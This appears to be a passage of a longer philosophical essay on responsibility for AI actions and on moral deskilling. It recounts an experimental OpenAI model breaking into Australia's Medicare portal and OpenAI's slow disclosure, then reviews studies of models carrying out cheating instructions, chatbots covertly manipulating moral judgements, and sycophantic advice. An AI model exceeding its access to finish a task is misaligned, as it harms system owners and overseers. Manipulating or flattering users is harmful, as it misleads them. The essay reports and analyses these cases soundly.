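In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the model internally without the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models are supposed to answer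 such questions from published statistics.

The model had trouble finding the figures. According to OpenAI's later account, it then examined the site's source code, found a way in, ran commands and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew about the breach and when. The times below are Australian, so some events happened a day earlier in the United States:

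| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The model enters the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team notices the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
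| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'*, the company recommended that the agency investigate the "security vulnerability" and offered to brief its staff. OpenAI disclosed in the email that one of its models had found and used the weakness, and said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The company contradicted that last claim in its public account less than three weeks later.

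In that account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. It also disclosed activity involving three other Australian agencies, although some of the material from those agencies was already public. SBS News reported in *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) that the company would send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee in Sydney.

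Kwon appeared on 6 October. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Kwon began with an apology and admitted, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." He called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately, having learned to do so "even with partial information". It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would monitor the training of new models more closely. He supported laws that would make companies report such breaches.

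### What OpenAI had to answer for

The break-in is the part of the case that best fits Matthias's argument. OpenAI says it didn't intend the access, and there is no evidence that anyone at the company foresaw that a question about skin medicines would lead to it. In June, the company may also have had less reason to expect a break-in than it had a month later, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a US technology firm.

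However, people at OpenAI decided to run the model without the full safeguards and let it reach outside websites. After the breach, the company added network restrictions and more monitoring, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). If it could have added them before June, it had more control than Matthias's programmer, who can't control a vehicle on Mars. Whether anyone is to blame for the break-in depends on what the company knew at the time about how its models behaved when they couldn't finish a task. If its engineers had seen similar behaviour in earlier tests, they would have little excuse.

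The delay in telling Australia is much easier to judge. The security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and the company sent its email four weeks later. No learning machine caused this delay, so even someone who fully accepts Matthias's argument can blame people at OpenAI for it. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at the rival company Anthropic, told the same inquiry that his firm would have reported a breach "within a matter of days or sooner".

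Kwon's testimony was something like public accountability, although he represents a private company, not a government. He explained the company's conduct to a committee that could question him, which an apology on a website doesn't allow. The committee could ask him about the model without deciding whether it was an agent. Altman's absence matters more for the consequences than for the explanation, because a committee can more easily hold a company to promises made by the person with the most authority.

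It is less clear whether anyone could explain why the model kept going after it ran into difficulty. OpenAI described the steps the model took, but those steps don't show whether it represented the files as off limits, or how much weight it gave that. Asking the model wouldn't settle this, since language models can misdescribe how they reached a decision. This gap in moral accountability could remain even if everyone agreed on whom to blame.

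The duty to prevent another breach doesn't depend on blame. Services Australia had to repair its portal whether or not the weakness was anyone's fault. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Australia's investigation also covers why the government's own systems failed to detect the intrusion.

### When a machine's agency becomes an excuse

The philosopher Deborah Johnson has long argued that computers aren't moral agents, and that calling them that distracts from the people who design and use them. A company could say that its AI system made the decision, much as a manager might blame an employee. Verdicchio and Perin (2022) write that if people treated AI systems as moral agents, humans might share responsibility with the systems, or somebody might argue that no human was responsible.

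OpenAI described its models as the ones who acted, telling reporters that "our models took actions we did not intend". But it also apologised, and none of its reported statements asked anyone to blame the model instead. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have used the excuse that Johnson worries about, though a company facing a large claim for damages might be more tempted to use it.

For Véliz, a model can't be a moral agent unless it has feelings, so any blame in the Medicare case has to fall on people. Those who believe that no algorithm can produce moral judgement would agree, and might add that it was a mistake to let a program decide how far to go in search of an answer. Neither view guarantees that a person is to blame whenever a machine isn't.

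Functionalists can allow that a machine might one day be to blame. They would ask whether this model could recognise that it had no permission to enter the portal, and could have stopped for that reason. If the model met Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency, they would count it as accountable for the breach, though not necessarily responsible. On the practice-based approach, people would ask which roles to give the model. It might give the inquiry a useful record of its actions, but it couldn't promise on OpenAI's behalf to report the next breach.

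None of these views excuses OpenAI. An employer who sends an untrained worker into a hospital's records room is at fault for doing so, even though the worker is a moral agent who is also at fault for reading the files. The model's agency would excuse the company only if the company could show that reasonable precautions couldn't have prevented what the model did.

### Sharing blame without dividing it

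If a machine is to blame for a decision, its makers are not usually any less to blame, though people often talk as if responsibility were a fixed amount to be divided, as money sometimes is. Suppose two nurses both know that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and each signs a form approving the drug. Either could have prevented the injury by refusing to sign. The second nurse's carelessness doesn't halve the first nurse's blame.

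Compensation works differently because the patient's loss is fixed. If he loses $30,000, he should receive $30,000, not $60,000. Even so, courts in many countries can hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole amount. The patient can collect it only once, and the wrongdoers then settle between themselves what each should pay.

Another party's involvement does reduce a person's blame if it changes what that person knew or could do. If the second nurse had falsely told the first that a new test had ruled out the allergy, the first would have a good excuse because she had been deceived, not because someone else was also to blame.

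The same reasoning applies to machines and their makers. Services Australia had a weakness in its portal, didn't detect the intrusion, and took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email. These may be failings, but none explains why OpenAI waited four weeks to write. If the model were also a moral agent, its wrongdoing wouldn't explain the wait either. Several parties can therefore share responsibility without reducing anyone's, though they needn't be equally to blame.

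Shared blame can still be a problem in practice. When many people have a duty to report an incident, each may assume that somebody else has. A company can reduce this risk by naming one person who must report, while still requiring the others to check.

To deal with any gaps that remain, Nyholm and Lang suggest that when medical AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect causes harm, those involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility, even if they aren't strictly to blame. A hospital might apologise to a patient for a wrong diagnosis that nobody could have prevented, and pay for further treatment. This could preserve trust, but a patient shouldn't have to depend on the hospital's goodwill. A company might also accept responsibility in words but refuse to pay for anything, so the law doesn't leave compensation entirely voluntary.

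### Liability without a theory of agency

Courts can decide who should pay without a theory of machine agency. In a negligence case, they ask whether a person or company failed to take reasonable care and whether this caused the harm. Learning machines can make such cases harder to win. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who points out that a defendant may not have foreseen what an unpredictable system would do. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless, so this problem matters less.

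The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, imposes strict liability for defective products and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. As adopted in 2024, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

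The directive would probably be little help in a case like the Medicare breach, even if the breach had happened in Europe. OpenAI hadn't released the experimental model, and only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, so a government agency couldn't. Reporting rules are more relevant. According to Fortune (2026), the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. If a 15-day limit had applied to the breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it sent its email.

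Australia's government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. A reporting deadline in such a law could apply to a company whether its model was a moral agent or only a tool. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new laws alone can close responsibility gaps. A company could report every breach on time and pay for all the damage while its engineers still thought preventing the next breach was someone else's job.

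## What reliance on machines does to people's own moral judgement

Even if a hospital knows who is responsible for its machines' decisions, its nurses may make worse moral judgements than they did before the machines arrived. Experiments show that machines can change people's moral verdicts and make it easier for them to cheat. Researchers have barely begun to measure whether relying on machines for years would also weaken people's ability to make moral judgements.

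### An app that is always right

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a phone's map gives directions. Someone who wonders whether the taste of a steak justifies an animal's suffering can type in the question and get the correct answer. Howell thinks that, even if moral questions have objective answers, relying on this app is objectionable in a way that relying on a map is not.

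One explanation is that the user learns what is right without learning why. Gudmunsen discusses an example from Alison Hills in which Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat, accepts a trustworthy friend's word that eating it is wrong. Her new belief may be true, but she may be unable to explain why eating meat is wrong or to tell whether the same reasons apply to eggs.

Suppose a nurse consults the app whenever a patient refuses medicine. Her patients get the right treatment, but she can't explain to a patient's worried daughter why it's right. She also has to know when and what to ask. If she doesn't notice that a patient is refusing out of fear, she may leave this out of her question, and then the app's answer won't help him, even if it's correct for the question she asked.

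Howell doubts that a lack of understanding is the whole problem. He describes Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it, but is bad at explaining her reasons and leaves that to others. He finds her more admirable in some ways than a man who can justify every verdict but had to get his basic values from the app. Howell thinks a good person's moral beliefs fit with her feelings and motives, whereas a belief from the app may have no connection with the user's feelings or motives. For example, a nurse who learns from the app that she should sit with a frightened patient might do so resentfully.

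Deferring can still be the right thing to do. The philosopher David Enoch argues that refusing to defer to someone better placed to judge can be reckless, because other people bear the risk of a mistake. *A plea for moral deference* also opposes the consensus that deferring is suspect. Howell accepts that people should often defer when they might otherwise do something seriously wrong, but he thinks the need to defer reveals a shortcoming in the person, not in the act. He also sees little wrong with relying on an expert for facts, such as whether an animal can suffer.

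Gudmunsen imagines a "Moral Decision Machine" that is less perfect than Howell's app. It searches an enormous database of past human decisions for a situation like the present one and does what the person did then, including any mistakes. Gudmunsen argues that the machine defers to the people in its records. A nurse who deferred to it would be relying on somebody else's decision about another patient, and nobody would have judged the case in front of her. Even if the machine always found the right answer, she would lack what the user of Howell's app lacks.

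### Losing a skill by not using it

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that relying on machines could lead to moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills through lack of use. In her view, virtues depend on skills people acquire through practice. An honest and kind person, for example, can tell when a blunt truth would help a friend and when it would only hurt. If machines take over the situations in which people practise these skills, people may lose them, and young people may never acquire them. Vallor also thought that technology could improve moral skills if people designed and used it well.

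Her argument is most convincing for beginners. A trainee who has never had to decide what to do about a refusal has had no chance to learn. An experienced nurse may lose less, because she still makes moral judgements about her colleagues, friends and children. She is more likely to lose a narrow skill if a machine always does the same task for her. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that this danger is hard to avoid, because people have good reason to delegate first to whichever system frees the most judgement for other things. It suggests that they reflect on how their own abilities may be declining, but a nurse who can no longer tell when a patient is afraid may not realise that this ability has gone.

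### Cheating through a machine

Reliance on machines can also change how people behave straight away. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed 597 participants ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it for them:

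| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Participants who wrote rules had to tell the program explicitly to report a two as a six, while those who turned the dial towards profit could let the program misreport the roll without telling it to. Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out what they are asking for. A second experiment, in which 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same percentages.

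The table probably exaggerates the differences between the methods. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been "honest" about 14 per cent of the time. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers that people or programs reported instead of sorting participants into categories.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model. In the die game, they did not ask models to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans to. In a game about paying tax to a charity, they wanted models to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and humans to declare 85.0 per cent. Humans and models differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost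 them money. Four models, all now old, carried out about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. People who delegate to a machine may therefore lose the check that a human agent's refusal would have provided.

Mensch and Ochasi (2025), in *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, argue that interacting with AI can trigger moral disengagement, in which people stop applying their own moral standards to what they do. The dial experiment fits this idea, but *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved better when they delegated, in a game where a group must cooperate to avoid a shared loss. Delegation might help when it commits people to a plan in advance, and do harm when it lets them avoid saying what they want.

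Such commitments might do harm in the long run. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model that includes conditional cooperators, people who cooperate only if they expect others to. In the model, an AI that prevents its user from acting selfishly makes the user's promise to cooperate credible, so conditional cooperators cooperate too. But this gives selfish people a material advantage, so conditional cooperators become rarer over time, and people eventually stop using the AI. The result can change if people are free to refuse to deal with one another. Nobody has observed this process in a real population.

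### How advice changes verdicts

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl published an influential early experiment on moral advice from chatbots in 2023. They had found that ChatGPT, soon after its release, sometimes recommended sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes advised against it. They showed participants one of these answers and asked whether it was right to push the man in the footbridge case. Of those who read advice in favour of the sacrifice, 63 per cent said yes, compared with 25 per cent of those who read advice against it.

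It seemed possible that ChatGPT's arguments had persuaded people. To test this, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, removed the arguments from some of the answers and told some participants that the advice came from a "moral advisor". The results for 1,269 participants who correctly remembered the advice and its source were:

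| Source of the advice | Said pushing was right after advice for it | Said pushing was right after advice against it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Neither the argument nor the source made a significant difference. This looks like moral deference, since people apparently adopted the verdict without needing a reason. But the reason may have been obvious from the question, which mentions saving five people. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a hard dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of it. If so, the effect could be much smaller for questions on which people have firm opinions, such as whether to steal from a patient.

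In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work. Fifty-three participants rated how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale. For four of the cases, they then talked with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. For another four, they talked with a chatbot about other things. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's initial rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five.

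Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower averaged 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 just after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. For the 26 people with ratings that it tried to raise, the averages were 3.19, 4.44 and 4.67. Ratings in the control cases hardly changed. Teng and colleagues say the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings weren't statistically significant.

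Part of the change might have happened without any persuasion. People who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one next time, and the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. The control cases don't rule this out, because their average was near the middle of the scale, where rises and falls cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that participants didn't notice the manipulation. Asking them directly would have given better evidence.

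A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became less willing to repair it. The flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or describe that person's point of view. Participants trusted the flattering model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A company that wants returning users therefore has a reason to sell a flattering chatbot, even though it makes users worse at seeing the other person's side.

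### Whether anyone has measured a loss of skill

None of these experiments measured a loss of moral skill. A person who changes her mind about a manager's favouritism may have good reasons, and may still be able to find the relevant facts in a new case. Conversely, a nurse who has relied on a machine for years might give the same verdicts as before but no longer be able to reach them alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes mistakenly trusting a machine in particular cases from letting it replace one's own judgement over the long term.

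Evidence about long-term effects is scarce even outside morality. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) gathered 584 empirical papers. Only 21 were specifically about recent AI, and these relied heavily on self-reports. The review describes work on moral deskilling as mostly conceptual. Because it searched for harms and didn't assess the quality of the individual studies, it can't show how common or serious such harms are.

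*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed AI users over three waves of surveys. Their confidence in solving difficult problems without help fell from 90.0 to 72.7 per cent. The paper treats the drop as evidence of lost skill, but people may also become less confident because they have learned how hard the problems are. Vallor's prediction remains plausible, but no published study appears to have tested it by tracking people's unaided moral skill over time while they relied on an AI adviser.

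### Advisers that ask questions or apply the user's values

Some philosophers want machines that would help people judge for themselves. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that would question the user about her view instead of giving a verdict. If a nurse thought that she should hide a diagnosis from a patient, it might ask what evidence she had that he didn't want to know, and whether she would want her own doctor to hide a diagnosis from her. She would have to supply the reasons, so she would get some of the practice that Vallor thinks people need.

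But questions can also be used to manipulate people. The chatbot in the experiment by Teng and colleagues steered people partly by asking questions. An assistant that always asked about the patient's distress and never about his right to know could lead the nurse to a conclusion while letting her believe she had reached it alone. A Socratic assistant would therefore have to raise considerations on both sides, and somebody would have to check that it did.

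Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a different adviser in 2018. The user would tell it her moral principles, and it would gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fitted those principles. This could help a person who cares about animals but has no time to investigate how every farm treats its animals. Howell calls a similar practice "derivative" deference, as when somebody asks a priest who shares their values to weigh those values for them. He finds this less troubling than adopting new values from an adviser, but it troubles him more when the user doesn't know which of her values led to the answer.

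An adviser that applies a user's stated values depends heavily on what she tells it. If she says she values loyalty above honesty, it may help her cover up a colleague's mistake. She might also discover what she really values only when she faces a particular case, and the machine could prevent that by deciding for her. It would do less harm if it showed which principle its advice was based on and how the advice would change under a different one.

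No published trial of either proposal seems to have tested users' moral skill afterwards. The closest evidence comes from *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025), which describes three pilot studies of structured exercises for people who oversee AI. It reports better moral reasoning among participants, but the exercises weren't conversations with an AI assistant, and the pilots were mainly meant to test whether the method was practical.

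Voinea, Landes and Uszkai argue that people can't develop moral virtues without intellectual ones, including careful attention and a willingness to work at interpretation. On this view, leaving the final verdict to the user isn't enough. An assistant that reads a patient's notes, picks out three considerations and asks the nurse to choose between them has already done much of the work that would have trained her.

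### Whether to build artificial moral agents at all

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that nobody had given good reasons to build artificial moral agents (robots with moral reasoning abilities), and that companies shouldn't develop them for sale until somebody did. They examined six reasons machine ethicists had offered: such machines are inevitable, would prevent harm, would earn public trust, would prevent immoral use, would reason better than people, and would help people understand human morality.

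They argue that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator that a caller may be having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator still makes the decision. Such a program has to be accurate, but it isn't obvious why it would also need to reason about ethics. For many machines, preventing harm may be an ordinary safety problem.

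*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains replies from eight researchers, who disagree among themselves. Susan and Michael Anderson say that companies are already developing autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, and that these machines will need ethical principles. The Andersons would keep people involved where there is no agreement about what is right. Fabio Fossa argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, handing the whole task to an autonomous machine hands over the moral part too. Alan Winfield doubts that it is wise to use such machines in the real world, but wants to build experimental ones to learn what moral behaviour requires.

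Adam Poulsen argues that there are too few human caregivers. He thinks care robots should adapt to each patient's values, for example by recognising that an elderly man needs company, but should make moral decisions only within limits set in advance. He would not give a surgical robot this freedom, because adjusting its goals during an operation could injure the patient.

The shortage of caregivers also matters for deskilling. A robot takes practice away from a nurse if it replaces her, but not if it visits somebody who would otherwise be alone. But a hospital that starts with robots on understaffed nights may later decide that it needs fewer nurses. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's caution is most convincing where a competent person is available and has time to decide.

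In a detailed 2021 reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan conclude that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly. They suggest asking which kinds of machine suit which settings and purposes, instead of whether to build them at all. This is a better question for a hospital, which might want a robot to decide whom to visit first but not whether to override a patient's refusal.

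### Design choices and a study that would test them

Whether a machine leaves room for human moral agency probably depends on several design choices. Designers can have a nurse record her own view before she sees the machine's, which keeps her in practice and reveals disagreements. They can let her read the case before the machine summarises it. They can have the machine point out people she has overlooked, even if she would rather hear that she is right. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues also give designers a reason to make users state exactly what they want done, and to let them do the task themselves, which 74 per cent of participants in two of the studies said they would prefer in future.

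These choices have drawbacks. A nurse with a deteriorating patient may not have time to write down her view, and if the machine is more accurate than she is, making her practise could harm somebody. A hospital could partly avoid this by having nurses practise on simulated cases, if judging those exercises the same skills as judging real ones.

To find out whether a machine adviser's design affects nurses' own moral judgement, researchers could randomly assign wards to a machine that gives verdicts, one that asks questions, one that applies each nurse's stated values, or no machine adviser. They would test the nurses beforehand and again after a year, both times on unfamiliar cases and without a machine. The nurses would have to find the relevant facts in a full set of notes, explain their decisions, and say what would change their minds. Assessors who didn't know which group a nurse was in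 would score the answers, and would accept a range of defensible verdicts so that a nurse wouldn't lose points just for changing her opinion.

The loss of skill due to a machine would be

loss = (*M*₀ − *M*₁) − (*C*₀ − *C*₁)

Here *M*₀ and *M*₁ are the average scores of the nurses who used the machine, before and after the year, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are those of the nurses who did not. If the first group fell from 70 to 60 and the second from 70 to 67, the loss would be seven points. A negative result would mean that the machine had left the nurses more skilled than they would have been without it.

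Vallor's argument implies that nurses who use the machine that gives verdicts will lose some of their skill, especially the trainees. Lara and Deckers's proposal would gain support if nurses who used the questioning machine lost less skill or improved. If the nurses' verdicts moved towards the machine's but their scores stayed the same, the machine would have changed their opinions without weakening their skill. The researchers should test everyone again some months after taking the machines away, because a skill that returns after a few weeks of practice is a much smaller loss than one that doesn't.
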